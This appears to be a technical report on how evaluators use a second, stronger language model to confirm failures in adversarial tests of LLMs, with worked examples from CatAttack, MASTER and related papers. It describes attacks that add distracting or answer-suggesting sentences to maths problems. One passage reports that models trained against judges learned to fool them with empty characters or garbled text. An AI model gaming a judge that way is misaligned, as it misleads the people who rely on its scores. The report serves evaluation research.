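# Using a second, stronger language model to confirm failures in adversarial evaluations

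## Adversarial tests and why a mismatch may not be an error

An adversarial evaluation changes a language model's test questions to try to make the model fail. While an ordinary test measures how many of a fixed set of questions the model answers correctly, an adversarial one measures how often it still answers them correctly when the wording, the numbers or the surrounding text changes. This gives some idea of whether the model can solve a kind of problem or only the particular problems it has seen before.

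The evaluator starts with an *original question* and its *reference answer*, the answer recorded as correct. An *alteration* rewords the question, extends it or changes something in it to produce the *altered input*. The *target model*, whose robustness is being tested, answers the altered input. In the *first stage*, fixed rules or a small model compare that answer with the reference answer, which takes little compute. If the two answers differ, there is a mismatch, and the simplest evaluations count every mismatch as a failure. Their main result is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted questions on which, by the evaluator's count, an alteration made the target model fail.

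Some alterations are meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. An early example, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), tested models on arithmetic problems with irrelevant information in them and found that telling the models to ignore such information helped. The original reference answer stays correct in these tests if the information really is irrelevant. Other alterations deliberately change the answer. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), changing one phrase in the conditions of elementary-school problems reduced the performance of leading models of the time by up to 60 percent. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) also use natural variations of simple problems in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*.

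When the answer changes, each variant needs a new reference answer. *Adversarial Math Word Problem Generation* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has GPT-4 write the solution to each word problem as a short program, which can recompute the answer when the numbers change. A careless change can still make the question nonsensical. In the paper's example, a class has six male students and half as many female students, so changing six to five gives 2.5 female students.

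Xie and colleagues also give a formula for the attack success rate. Let OA be the model's accuracy on the original problems, and AA the share of problems on which it answers every variant correctly. Then

attack success rate = (OA − AA) / OA.

With 100 variants of each of 100 problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 91 percent to 52 percent under the strictest method, which means it failed on 39 of the 91 problems it had originally solved, or 43 percent. A problem counts as broken if the model answers even one variant incorrectly. A single faulty comparison can therefore also make a problem count as broken, so repeated attempts need care.

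A mismatch by itself shows only that two answers differ. Many evaluators therefore add a *second stage*, in which a language model, usually a stronger one, re-examines the flagged cases and confirms or rejects each as a failure. This model is called the *second-stage judge*. One evaluation, in which the researchers re-examined the flagged cases by hand, shows how much can depend on this second check.

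### CatAttack: from 2,000 questions to about 55 errors

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CatAttack, an automated search for short, irrelevant sentences that make a model get mathematical problems wrong. The method is named after one such sentence, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The figures and examples below come from the March 2025 version of the paper. A later version appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling the same year. It covers more models and 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, according to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's*, a summary by the machine-learning software maker Weights & Biases.

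The pipeline has three models in it besides the one that the authors finally want to test:

1. An attacker, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives a question, its reference answer and a record of earlier attempts. Its instructions are to add words before or after the question and to leave the question itself intact. It then criticises its own altered version and revises it.
2. A proxy target, DeepSeek V3, answers the altered question. The final target, DeepSeek R1, is a reasoning model: it writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, which makes thousands of trial attacks slow and expensive. V3 is a weaker and cheaper model from the same family.
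3. A judge compares V3's answer with the reference answer. If they agree, the attacker tries again, up to 20 times.

Altered questions that defeat V3 then go to R1, to see whether the attack transfers.

The judge's instructions are to extract the final answer from the reference and from the response, accept any of several listed options, and treat equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. They don't include checking whether the altered question still has the old answer. The default judge in Collinear AI's public code for *CatAttack* is GPT-4o mini, a small model, and in this report's terms it is a first stage. The only check on meaning inside the loop is left to the attacker, the same model whose task is to produce a wrong answer.

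| Step | Cases | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sampled | 2,000 | |
| V3 answers the original correctly | 1,618 | 81% |
| V3's answer mismatches after an alteration | 574 | 35% |
| R1's answer also mismatches | 114 | 20% |
| Altered problem keeps the original meaning (hand check) | about 68 | 60% |
| R1's answer is also wrong (hand check) | about 55 | 80% |

The authors dropped 382 questions that V3 already got wrong, so that the attack's success rate would not include errors V3 made without it. Dropping them also makes the 35 percent figure consistent with Xie and colleagues' formula, because V3's accuracy on the remaining questions is 100 percent before the attack.

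For the last two rows, the authors examined the successful attacks on R1 themselves. They first checked whether each altered problem still meant the same as the original, then solved the altered problems independently and compared their solutions with R1's. About 60 percent of the problems were consistent with the original, and in about 80 percent of those R1's answer differed from the human solution. The paper gives only percentages, but applying them to all 114 cases leaves roughly 55 (114 × 0.6 × 0.8), which lowers the transfer rate from 20 percent to a little under 10.

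So more than half of the apparent successes on R1 were false. In about 45 cases, the alteration had changed the problem itself, which the attacker's instructions forbade. In about 14 more, the problem was intact and R1's answer agreed with the authors' solution, but the judge had marked it incorrect.

The surviving share of 48 percent can't be assumed to hold for the 574 mismatches on V3. If an added sentence changes the problem, a stronger model that solves the new problem correctly will also give an answer that differs from the old reference answer. Such cases probably transfer more easily than true errors do, so they may well make up a larger share of the 114 that transferred than of the 574. The 35 percent success rate on V3 is therefore uncorrected, and the paper offers no way to correct it.

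### Four outcomes of a check

Measuring how well a check works requires two definitions. A *valid input* is an altered input that is clear, solvable and paired with a correct reference answer. A *real failure* is a valid input to which the target model gave a wrong answer. Real failures are the "positive" cases in every formula that follows. Any check, whether a rule, a small model or a second-stage judge, is right when it confirms a real failure or rejects a case that isn't one, and wrong when it rejects a real failure or confirms a case that isn't one.

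| | Check confirms a failure | Check does not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure | correct confirmation (TP) | missed failure (FN) |
| Any other case | false confirmation (FP) | correct rejection (TN) |

The letters abbreviate true and false positives and negatives. A *false confirmation* can occur because the input is invalid or because the target model's answer is right. A *missed failure* can occur because the first stage misses the case or because the judge rejects it. Three ratios can be calculated from the table.

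- *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the check confirms, TP / (TP + FN).
- *Specificity* is the share of other cases that it rejects, TN / (TN + FP).
- *Precision* is the share of confirmed failures that are real, TP / (TP + FP).

For CatAttack's automatic judge on R1, TP is about 55 and FP about 59, which gives a precision of about 0.48. The judge's sensitivity is unknown, because R1 answered 574 altered questions and CatAttack checked only the answers that the judge had flagged. The other 460 may include real failures where the judge mistook a wrong answer for a right one, and only a hand check could show how many. They may also include answers that reached the expected number through an invalid step, but these count as correct here because a real failure is defined only by the final answer. Wrong answers that matched a wrong reference don't count as real failures either,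 because a question with a wrong reference is an invalid input by definition.

### Five causes of a mismatch

A mismatch can come about in five ways.

1. *A right answer in another form.* The target model writes 1/2 where the reference has 0.5, or gives the value of an option where the reference has its letter. The judge's prompt in CatAttack tries to deal with this, as do the rule-based matchers that many evaluators use for the same purpose.
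2. *A wrong reference.* The recorded answer was incorrect from the beginning, or somebody miscalculated the new answer after an alteration.
3. *An altered meaning.* The change has turned the problem into a different one, or into one with no clear answer, and the reference belongs to the old problem.
4. *A random error.* The target model is wrong, but it would sometimes have been wrong on the original question too. Language models usually pick their words with an element of chance, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.
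5. *An error caused by the alteration.* The model is wrong, and without the alteration it would have been right.

An adversarial evaluation is meant to find only the fifth. Random errors also count as real failures under the definition above, because the input is valid and the answer is wrong. The definition deliberately includes them because a reader with one question and one answer can often tell that the answer is wrong, but seldom why. To separate random errors from induced ones, the evaluator has to run the original question many times and compare its error rate with that of the adversarial version.

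Rajeev and colleagues did run such a comparison in a later experiment. They chose three sentences that had worked well, added each to 225 new problems, and tested every original and altered problem six times. R1 had a random error rate of 1.5 percent, or between three and four problems. The rate rose to 4.5 percent, or about ten problems, when they counted a success if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. This combined count includes three altered versions of each problem, so a random error had three chances to occur.

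Used individually, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. A factor of 1.0 means no increase, so every mismatch after that sentence could be a random error. If the paper numbers its sentences the same way throughout, the sentence that had no effect was the remark about cats, although according to the abstract that remark more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The meaning of "attack success rate" also changes. On V3 it was a share of questions. In the later experiment, and in the code from Collinear AI, it is the factor by which the error rate grows. The abstract describes that factor as an increase of more than 300 percent, as does a heading in *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, an article on the news site The Decoder. But a rise from 1.5 to 4.5 percent is a tripling, or an increase of 200 percent.

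### The published examples, solved by hand

The paper shows three altered problems, each with V3's answers before and after the attack. All three are easy enough to solve by hand, and each has a different outcome.

V3's second answer to the coin problem is a plain error. The problem asks how likely it is that at least 10 of 12 fair coin flips are heads, given that the first two are heads. That requires at least eight heads in the remaining ten flips. There are 45 ways to get exactly eight, 10 ways to get nine and one way to get ten, so 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences qualify, and the probability is 7/128. V3 gave this answer to the original problem, but when the remark about sleeping cats was added, it answered 7/32, four times the correct value. The remark is irrelevant to the coin flips, so the input is still valid and the correct answer is unchanged. One pair of answers cannot show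 whether the remark caused the error.

The shop problem is harder to classify. Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and takes 10 months to earn back the opening cost. Kim must therefore make a monthly profit of $2,500, which requires revenue of $4,000. The attacker added the sentence "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments," and V3's answer changed to $4,625. That answer follows if the advice is read as a condition on Kim. If 20 percent of each month's profit goes into savings, only 80 percent is left to pay back the opening cost, so the profit must be $2,500 / 0.8 = $3,125 and the revenue must be $3,125 + $1,500 = $4,625.

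It is unclear whether V3 was wrong. Most readers would probably ignore the advice, since it does not mention Kim, and answer $4,000. But the advice is about earnings, as is the problem, so a careful pupil might think it was meant to be used. The pupil would then have to decide what "earnings" means. If it means revenue, the equation becomes 0.8R − 1,500 = 2,500, and R is $5,000. The words "at least" add to the ambiguity because they allow any higher rate of saving. With three defensible answers, the problem is a poor test of whether a model can calculate.

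The same sentence does no such harm in an appendix example, where it follows a question about the function f(x) = 2x² − ln x. The question asks for which k the function fails to be monotonic (steadily rising or steadily falling) on an interval from k − 2 to k + 1 inside its domain. The function turns at x = 1/2, so the interval must contain that point and also lie within x > 0, where the logarithm exists. This gives 2 ≤ k < 5/2, which was R1's answer to the original question. With the savings advice attached, R1 ignored the domain requirement and let k run from −1/2 to 5/2. Nobody could read advice about savings as a condition on k, so this is a real failure. Whether an added sentence is irrelevant depends on the question it follows, so an evaluator who has approved a sentence once still has to check it against each new problem.

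The weight problem is the strangest of the three because, taken at face value, the attack corrected a wrong answer. Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves one-fourth of Bob's. If J and B are their weights, B − 3J = B/4, so B = 4J. Since J + B = 200, Bob weighs 160 pounds. The attacker added the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", and in the paper's table V3's answer changes from 171.43 to 160.

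Something must be wrong, because the questions that V3 initially got wrong had already been excluded. The two answers may have been printed in the wrong order. V3 would then have moved from 160 to 171.43, towards the suggested 175, and the case would be a real failure. Or the dataset's reference answer may be 171.43, the result of replacing one-fourth with one-half in the problem, which is a mistake that a person or a model preparing a dataset could make. V3's first answer would then have matched a wrong reference, and its correct answer of 160 would have been recorded as a successful attack. The published table is consistent with both explanations.

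R1's response to another problem with the same added question is a much clearer case. In a triangle with AB = 86 and AC = 97, a circle centred at A and passing through B meets side BC again at X, and BX and CX are whole numbers. A standard theorem gives CX × BC = 97² − 86² = 2,013. Since BC must be longer than CX and shorter than 86 + 97 = 183, the only factorisation that fits is 33 × 61, so BC is 61. R1 found this answer on the original question. On the altered one, it misapplied the theorem, reached a contradiction and answered 175, explaining that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175". A single response rarely gives such direct evidence that the alteration caused the error.

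### Two questions for the second stage

Each of these verdicts required reading the altered problem and solving it from scratch, rather than comparing the target model's answer with the reference answer. Evaluators give both tasks to a second-stage judge. The judge first checks whether the input is valid, meaning that the altered problem has a clear answer and the reference gives that answer. If the alteration was meant to preserve meaning, this check includes whether the old and new wordings are equivalent. The judge then checks whether the target model's answer is wrong, regardless of its form. It should confirm a failure only if the input is valid and the model's answer is wrong.

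## Comparing answers and re-checking the mismatches

A second-stage judge could read every answer that the target model gives, but this would be expensive, and most answers are easy to check without it. Evaluators therefore often arrange the two stages as a *cascade*, in which the judge reads only what a cheaper check has rejected:

1. Extract the final answer from the target model's response.
2. Compare it with the reference answer by fixed rules. If the two match, count the answer as right and stop.
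3. If they don't match, send the case to a language model.
4. Record the language model's verdict as the final one.

*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cascade in unusual detail. The paper studies the internal states of models while they reason, which required many responses labelled right or wrong. The rules for extracting an answer depend on the type of question. For school word problems, they find the prefix "Answer:", take the last number after it, and remove commas and trailing zeros, so that "1,000.0" becomes "1000". For multiple-choice questions, they take the letter. For competition mathematics, the model has to put its answer in a box, and the rules delete all spaces from the contents of the last box before comparing them with the reference.

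The printed pattern for word problems has no minus sign, so it would extract 5 from −5. It would also extract only the 128 from 7/128. This does little harm when the answers are positive whole numbers, but an alteration that changes the numbers can easily produce a negative answer or a fraction.

Some responses have no final answer, usually because the model reached its length limit. Jiang and colleagues drop them. In an adversarial evaluation, an added sentence can make a model reason for longer, so dropping these responses may hide an effect of the alteration. But counting them as mismatches would record wrong answers that the model never gave.

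In the third step, Llama-3-70B-Instruct receives the question, the reference answer and the whole response, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Jiang and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with more than 95 percent of them. Their account of the fourth step contradicts the rest of the method, because it counts a response as right only if it passes both the rules and the judge. The judge is used only on responses that have already failed the rules, so it could never change a result. Yet they added it because the rules treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. In a cascade like this, a response has to count as right if either check accepts it.

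### Why the rules come first

Comparing answers by rule first and sending only the mismatches to a language model works well if the rules seldom accept a wrong answer, even if they often reject a right one. The language model can correct a wrongful rejection, but it doesn't check accepted answers, so it can't catch failures that the rules missed.

In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared rule-based checks and a language model with human judgement on 400 answers to unaltered questions. The rules rejected 99.2 percent of the wrong answers (their sensitivity to failures) and accepted 93.4 percent of the right ones (their specificity). The language model rejected 97.6 percent of the wrong answers and accepted 95.6 percent of the right ones.

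Suppose a target model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the rules perform as they did in this comparison. They would reject about 63 right answers and nearly all of the 50 wrong ones, for roughly 112 mismatches. More than half of these mismatches would be right answers, even though the rules reject fewer than one right answer in fourteen. The cascade sends only these 112 cases to the language model instead of all 1,000. An answer counts as a failure only if both checks reject it, so the cascade rejects at most as many right answers as the language model would alone. But the cascade misses a wrong answer if either check accepts it, which at these rates would happen to between 2.4 and 3.2 percent of wrong answers.

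The saving depends on how many answers the rules accept, so it can be small for a weak target model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *StudyBench*, a physics benchmark, to measure how much models learn from textbooks. Their rules cover nine types of answer, including numbers, equations, intervals and short phrases, and a DeepSeek model re-examines every answer the rules reject. They studied the two stages on 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that made 24 attempts at each of 280 parts of olympiad problems. The rules accepted 739 answers, and the DeepSeek model accepted 1,753 of the remaining 5,981, or 29 percent. The DeepSeek model still had to check 89 percent of the answers, but measured accuracy rose from 11 to 37 percent.

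These figures show how often the language model overruled the rules, but not how often it was right to. Chen and colleagues assumed that the model would have accepted all 739 answers that the rules accepted, and then treated the cascade's own verdicts as correct. On that basis, the rules have perfect precision in accepting answers but find only 30 percent of the right ones. A lenient judge that accepted many wrong answers would make the rules look just as bad, and the paper has no human labels to check for this.

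### Right answers that rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about the rules in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematical datasets and had GPT-4o label each as right or wrong, after confirming on 1,000 examples that its labels closely matched human ones. They then tested three widely used rule-based programs on one strong reasoning model's answers. More than 99 percent of the answers these programs accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 86 percent of the right answers on average, and 78 percent on the hardest dataset.

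The rules also did worse on stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers. As the target model improves, it makes fewer real errors and the rules wrongly reject more of its correct answers, so a larger share of the mismatches are false. A cascade that needed little help from a language model may therefore need much more when the target is a stronger model.

To study what wrongly rejected answers have in common, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models re-examine about 226,000 responses that a rule-based program had marked wrong. Both models accepted 87,000 of them, or 38.5 percent. The authors checked 200 of these by hand and found only one that was wrong. They did not report a similar check of the responses that one or both models rejected, so the true share of right answers may be higher.

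The most common cause was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation. The table gives some pairs that a person would accept immediately. The interval is R1's answer to the question about 2x² − ln x, written two ways. The other pairs come from Huang and colleagues or Chen and colleagues.

| Difference | One form | Another form |
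|---|---|---|
| Unit of time | 3 hours | 180 minutes |
| Unit of angle | 90° | 0.5π |
| Notation | 2 ≤ k < 5/2 | [2, 5/2) |
| Name of a constant | k | k with the subscript B |
| Wording | tidal forces | differential gravitational pull |

Programmers can add a rule for each of these, but Xu and colleagues distinguish 31 subtypes, and a new dataset can easily add more. The problem is worse in an adversarial evaluation, because a change in the answer's form can look the same as a successful attack. For example, if an added sentence about minutes leads the target model to answer in minutes, the rules flag a mismatch on the altered question but not on the original.

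Huang and colleagues tested language models as judges only on answers that the rules had rejected, which is the right test for a second stage. On a full set of answers, most of a judge's score would come from easy matches, which never reach the judge in a cascade. Random guessing had a precision of 17 percent, which implies that about one in six rejected answers was right. A general reasoning model with seven billion parameters recovered 59 percent of these right answers, and 79 percent of the answers it accepted were right. A smaller model trained to check answers recovered 86 percent, with a precision of 90 percent.

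Both are small models from 2025, which the authors chose because they wanted to run them during training. A current leading model would presumably do better.

The share of rejected answers that were right also varies widely, from about 17 percent here to 29 percent in StudyBench, where no human checked them, and 38.5 percent in TinyV, so an evaluator can't use any of these numbers to correct another evaluation.

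Huang and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can be easier to fool. When they used judges to reward models in training, some models learned to produce text that made the judge accept wrong answers. Simple tricks such as empty characters or garbled text fooled every judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, while judges that give a verdict directly were more robust. Chen and colleagues use only their rules as a training reward. In an evaluation, nobody trains the target model against the judge, so this danger is smaller. However, an automated attacker keeps changing the question until the judge reports a failure, and this search can find the judge's mistakes as well as the target model's.

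### Judging with the reference or solving the problem

The simplest second call checks only whether two answers are equivalent. In StudyBench, the judge receives the problem, the reference solution and answer, the target model's full solution, and the extracted answer. It is instructed to decide only whether the final answers are equivalent, with a tolerance of about 2 percent for estimates, and not to grade the derivation. Such a judge can recognise a right answer in another form, and may also notice an extraction error because it has the full solution, but it is not asked to check whether the reference is correct.

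If the reference for CatAttack's weight problem was 171.43, such a judge will correctly find that the right answer, 160, differs from it and will confirm a failure that never happened. A more capable judge makes the same mistake if it follows its instructions. The two judges in TinyV did identify questions with wrong reference answers, but only three among more than 250,000 problems, and their task was to compare answers, not to look for wrong references.

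Alternatively, the judge can solve the altered problem itself before it reads either answer. Since the rule-based comparison has already shown that the target model's answer differs from the reference, there are three possible results.

| Judge's own answer | Likely explanation | Example from CatAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the reference | Real failure | Coins: judge and reference 7/128, target 7/32 |
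| Equals the target model's answer | Wrong reference, or an altered meaning | Weights: judge and target 160, reference 171.43 |
| Equals neither | Ambiguous problem, or an error by the judge | Shop: judge $5,000, reference $4,000, target $4,625 |

The verdicts in the examples are hypothetical, but each follows from a correct or at least defensible solution. The middle row is the most useful because it reveals cases that a comparison with the reference always gets wrong. It is also the riskiest, because if the judge makes the same mistake as the target model, the two agree and a real failure looks like a bad reference. This is quite possible when both are given the same misleading sentence.

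A judge also has to be able to solve the problem. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026) tested ten models on 660 linear algebra problems, with matrices from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5, and used a judge to classify the 1,156 wrong answers by type of error. The judge, a Gemini model, first solves each problem from scratch, except for eigenvalue problems, where it receives the certified answer. Gemini had solved every other kind of problem in the benchmark perfectly, but all ten models got almost every 5 × 5 eigenvalue problem wrong, so a judge's own solution would have been useless there.

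Any evaluator can take the same precaution by first testing the judge on the original questions, then accepting its answer over the reference answer only for the kinds of questions it can solve.

### MASTER and the joint verdict

Neither a comparison nor a fresh solution asks directly whether the alteration has preserved the meaning of the question. Hou and colleagues include this in their system, MASTER (short for Math Stress Tester). It has a rewriter, a target model and a verifier, which does the work of the judge. For a question *x* with reference answer *a*, it proceeds as follows:

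1. Start five independent streams, each with a record that contains only *x* and *a*.
2. In each stream, the rewriter reads the question and the record and writes an altered input *x′*.
3. The target model answers *x′* with *a′*.
4. The verifier receives *x*, *a*, *x′* and *a′*. It first compares the meaning of the two questions, then compares the two answers, and returns one of the letters A to D.
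5. The stream adds *x′*, *a′* and the verdict to its record. If the verdict is D, all streams stop and the question counts as a failure. Otherwise the stream goes back to step 2, for up to three rounds.

The rewriter has up to 15 attempts at each question. Each of the four letters stands for one combination of two yes-or-no judgements, and only D means a failure.

| | *a′* equals *a* | *a′* differs from *a* |
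|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | The target model passes | Failure (D) |
| Meaning changed | Invalid input | Invalid input |

One of the paper's examples is a question about Kylar, who buys 16 glasses. One glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60 percent of that price, so eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 cost $64. The rewriter added a $10 vase and asked for the price of the glasses alone. The meaning is intact and the answer is still $64. Llama-3-8B worked out the $64 but then added the $10 for the vase and answered $74, so D is the correct verdict. On the same altered question, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mistakenly priced each glass at 60 percent of the one before and arrived at about $12.50.

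Hou and colleagues use no rule-based stage in this loop and call the verifier on every altered input, including those that the target model answers correctly. This takes more verifier calls than a cascade would, but it gives the rewriter feedback after each attempt on whether it changed the meaning or only failed to mislead the target model, so it can adjust the next attempt. An evaluator who doesn't need this feedback could compare the answers by rules first and call the verifier only when they differ.

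The verifier can detect an altered meaning, the most common fault among CatAttack's apparent successes on R1. It is much less likely to detect a wrong reference answer, because it compares *a′* with *a* and is never asked to solve either question. If the original reference was wrong and the rewriter preserved the meaning, a correct answer receives a D. Human annotators later upheld nearly all of a sample of the D verdicts, but they also compared answers with the recorded one, so they could easily have missed the same error.

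Such cases should be rare, since MASTER starts only from questions on which the target model's first answer matched the reference. The model would have to make the same mistake as the reference and then correct it after the alteration, which may have happened with the weight problem. Cut-off responses could be a more common source of false verdicts. The limit was 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) on all but the hardest test set, and a response that stops before its final answer cannot equal *a*.

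Making both judgements in a single call costs less than using two, and the four letters at least record the reason for each rejection, unlike a plain "real failure" or "not a real failure". Rajeev and colleagues kept the two questions separate when they checked CatAttack by hand. Only that separation lets us tell that altered meanings invalidated about three times as many apparent failures as misjudged answers did.

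But in a joint call, the verifier has the target model's answer while it compares the questions. An answer that fits a strange reading of the altered question may lead the verifier to judge that the meaning has changed, and an obvious error may lead it to judge that the question is sound. Hou and colleagues did not test for this.

Two separate calls avoid the problem if the first receives only the two questions and the reference. Its verdict on validity then applies to every target model. Hou and colleagues, for example, took the altered questions that the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had failed and gave them to three other models, the smallest of which failed on 73 percent. With a separate check, one call per question would have been enough to judge validity for all four models. The disadvantage is that a real failure has to pass both calls. If each call passes 95 percent of real failures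 and their errors are independent, only about 90 percent will pass both.

### Blind and informed second calls

When a first check has given a verdict, the evaluator must decide whether to show it to the model doing the second check. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) keep it hidden. They studied Garak, an open-source program that sends a language model prompts designed to draw out unsafe responses and reports how many succeed. These tests have no reference answers. Garak's built-in checks are mostly rules, such as searches for common refusal phrases, and they can be badly wrong, both by flagging safe responses and by missing unsafe ones.

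Erez and colleagues ran a second check on the same responses, with Grok 4.1 as the judge, and measured how often the two verdicts differed in each of 25 categories of attack. Re-examining only the reported successes would have left all the missed ones uncorrected. In 22 categories, the verdicts differed on more than 5 percent of the responses. They then gave the responses in those categories to a third model, GPT-5.2, without showing it either earlier verdict. Its instructions break the decision into several checks before the final yes or no.

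Garak's own checks agreed with GPT-5.2, the blind verifier, 72 percent of the time, and Grok agreed with it 89 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 couldn't have copied their verdicts because it never saw them, so the agreement is evidence about the first checks, though not a direct measure of their accuracy. Two language models may share habits that a list of phrases doesn't have, which would favour Grok in the comparison. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 93 percent of 200 responses, and most of its errors were attacks it reported as successful but the human considered failures.

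Most of the improvement came from replacing the built-in checks in the few categories with the largest gains, which raised agreement from 72 to 82 percent for an additional 15 cents per scan. Replacing all 22 raised it to 89 percent but cost $5.25. So even where a cascade doesn't fit, an evaluator can save money by finding out which kinds of question need the second call.

A blind verifier with no reference has to judge every case independently, which for mathematical problems means solving them. Its answer can reveal that the first check and the reference are both wrong, but if a problem is too hard for it, its disagreement is very weak evidence that either is wrong.

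After the first judge labels an error, Agarwal and colleagues make a second call to Gemini that includes the label, the original response and a question specific to that label, but not the first judge's reasoning. For a supposed sign error, for example, the question is whether the wrong answer and the correct one have the same magnitude. If they don't, the error must be arithmetic. The second judge can confirm the label, replace it, or flag the case for review. It confirmed the first judge's label in 82 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the size of the matrix.

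An informed call can test one definite claim, which is easier than starting over. However, the label also suggests an answer. Hiding the reasoning prevents the second judge from accepting an argument just because it sounds plausible, but the judge may still look for evidence that the label is correct. The second call was never run without the label, so it's impossible to say how many of the confirmed answers the judge would have reached independently. A correction is more informative than a confirmation because the judge reached it despite the suggested answer. Since the same model makes both calls, any mistake that comes from a gap in its knowledge of linear algebra is likely to go uncorrected.

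The second call in LinAlg-Bench also has no label for a faulty question or a wrong reference answer. Its ten general labels cover errors such as those of sign, arithmetic and copying, and include one for right values in the wrong format and one for errors that fit nowhere else. The missing label does little harm in LinAlg-Bench because a computer algebra program certified the reference answers. In an adversarial evaluation, a judge with the same labels would have to assign an error to a right answer whenever the reference was wrong.

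## Checking that the altered input is still valid

If an alteration is meant to keep the answer the same, the judge compares the meaning of the original and altered wordings. If it is meant to change the answer, the judge checks the new reference answer against the altered problem.

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asks for the value of p in 24 = 2p and offers 4, 8, 12 and 24. The answer is still 12 if the question is reworded as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", so a target model that answers 8 to this version has made a real error. But if the equation becomes 24 = 3p, 8 is correct, and the altered question is valid only if its reference answer is changed to 8.

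### Why similarity scores fail

Evaluators have long compared the meanings of two texts with programs that typically turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the angle between the two lists. The resulting score, *cosine similarity*, is close to 1 for texts about the same thing in similar words, but a small difference in wording can change the answer. For example, the equations 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p are hard to separate this way because they differ in only one character, yet they have different solutions.

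Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, measured how much these scores miss. They studied attacks that replace a few words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label for the text, such as whether a film review is positive. In one example, replacing "best" with "worst" changes the label from positive to negative. The new label is correct, but a simple count would include this as a successful attack. The table compares the reported success rates (in percent) with the rates that remained after humans or GPT-4 removed altered texts whose meaning had changed. BERTScore is one of the study's three similarity measures.

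| Attack | Reported success | BERTScore | Success after human check | Success after GPT-4 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1 | 95.7 | 45.2 | 39.7 |
| PWWS | 87.6 | 94.7 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| F-Alzantot | 94.3 | 95.3 | 28.8 | 35.3 |
| TextFooler | 98.8 | 96.0 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| BAE | 99.6 | 95.1 | 11.7 | 13.3 |

The similarity scores are almost the same for all five attacks, while the success rate after the human check ranges from 12 to 45 percent. TextFooler has the highest similarity and the second-lowest rate of valid successes.

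A stricter cut-off helps only a little. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested six cut-offs between 0.75 and 0.99 for an attack that swaps words in questions about a supplied text. At 0.99, the attack appeared to succeed on 80 percent of questions with one small target model and 83 percent with another. A language model that checked the meaning directly reduced these rates to 20 and 17 percent, so it rejected at least three quarters of the apparent successes. The percentages suggest samples of only 12 to 15 questions per model, but the checking model rejected an even larger share at every lower cut-off.

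### From human votes to model judges

Human annotators are the older alternative to similarity scores. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark, AdvGLUE, made by applying 14 attack methods to five language tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most altered texts first had to pass automatic filters and then went to five paid annotators, who did the task themselves. A text stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them gave it the original label. The annotators didn't have to compare meanings, because if people who read only the altered text still give the original answer, that answer is still correct.

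About 10 percent of the altered texts survived. Automatic filters removed 60 to 80 percent, either because the text didn't fool all three of the models that Wang and colleagues attacked or because too many words had changed. A text that fools only one model may still be valid, so the abstract overstates the attacks' failures when it attributes the entire 90 percent loss to changed meanings and misled annotators. The annotators still rejected a large share of the texts that remained, between 50 and 70 percent. They removed 30 to 40 percent because they disagreed with one another, and another 20 to 30 percent because they agreed on a different label.

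Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 score nearly 14,000 altered texts from 1 (a completely different meaning from the original) to 5 (an identical meaning) and explain each score. They then trained TinyLlama, which has only 1.1 billion parameters, on these scores and explanations, because an attack that checks every candidate text needs a checker that uses little compute.

In a pilot, GPT-4's score was within one point of the human score 99 percent of the time, but a one-point difference can determine whether an attack counts as successful. When BAE attacked a news classifier, its reported success rate of 96.8 percent fell to 15.5 percent if the altered text had to score at least 2, and to 1.3 percent if it had to score 3.

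### Equivalence as entailment in both directions

Liang and colleagues use a yes-or-no definition, which needs no cut-off, and so do Sharma and colleagues. Two questions are *semantically equivalent* if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A question is neither true nor false, so the test applies to the conditions the question states. Both versions must also ask for the same thing. For example, a question that asks for the value of 2p in the equation 24 = 2p has the same condition as the original but asks for a different quantity, and its answer is 24.

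Entailment has to hold in both directions. Suppose a rewording of CatAttack's coin problem leaves out the condition that the first two flips are heads. The original still entails the rewording, but not the reverse, and the correct answer drops from 7/128 (5.5 percent) to 79/4096 (1.9 percent).

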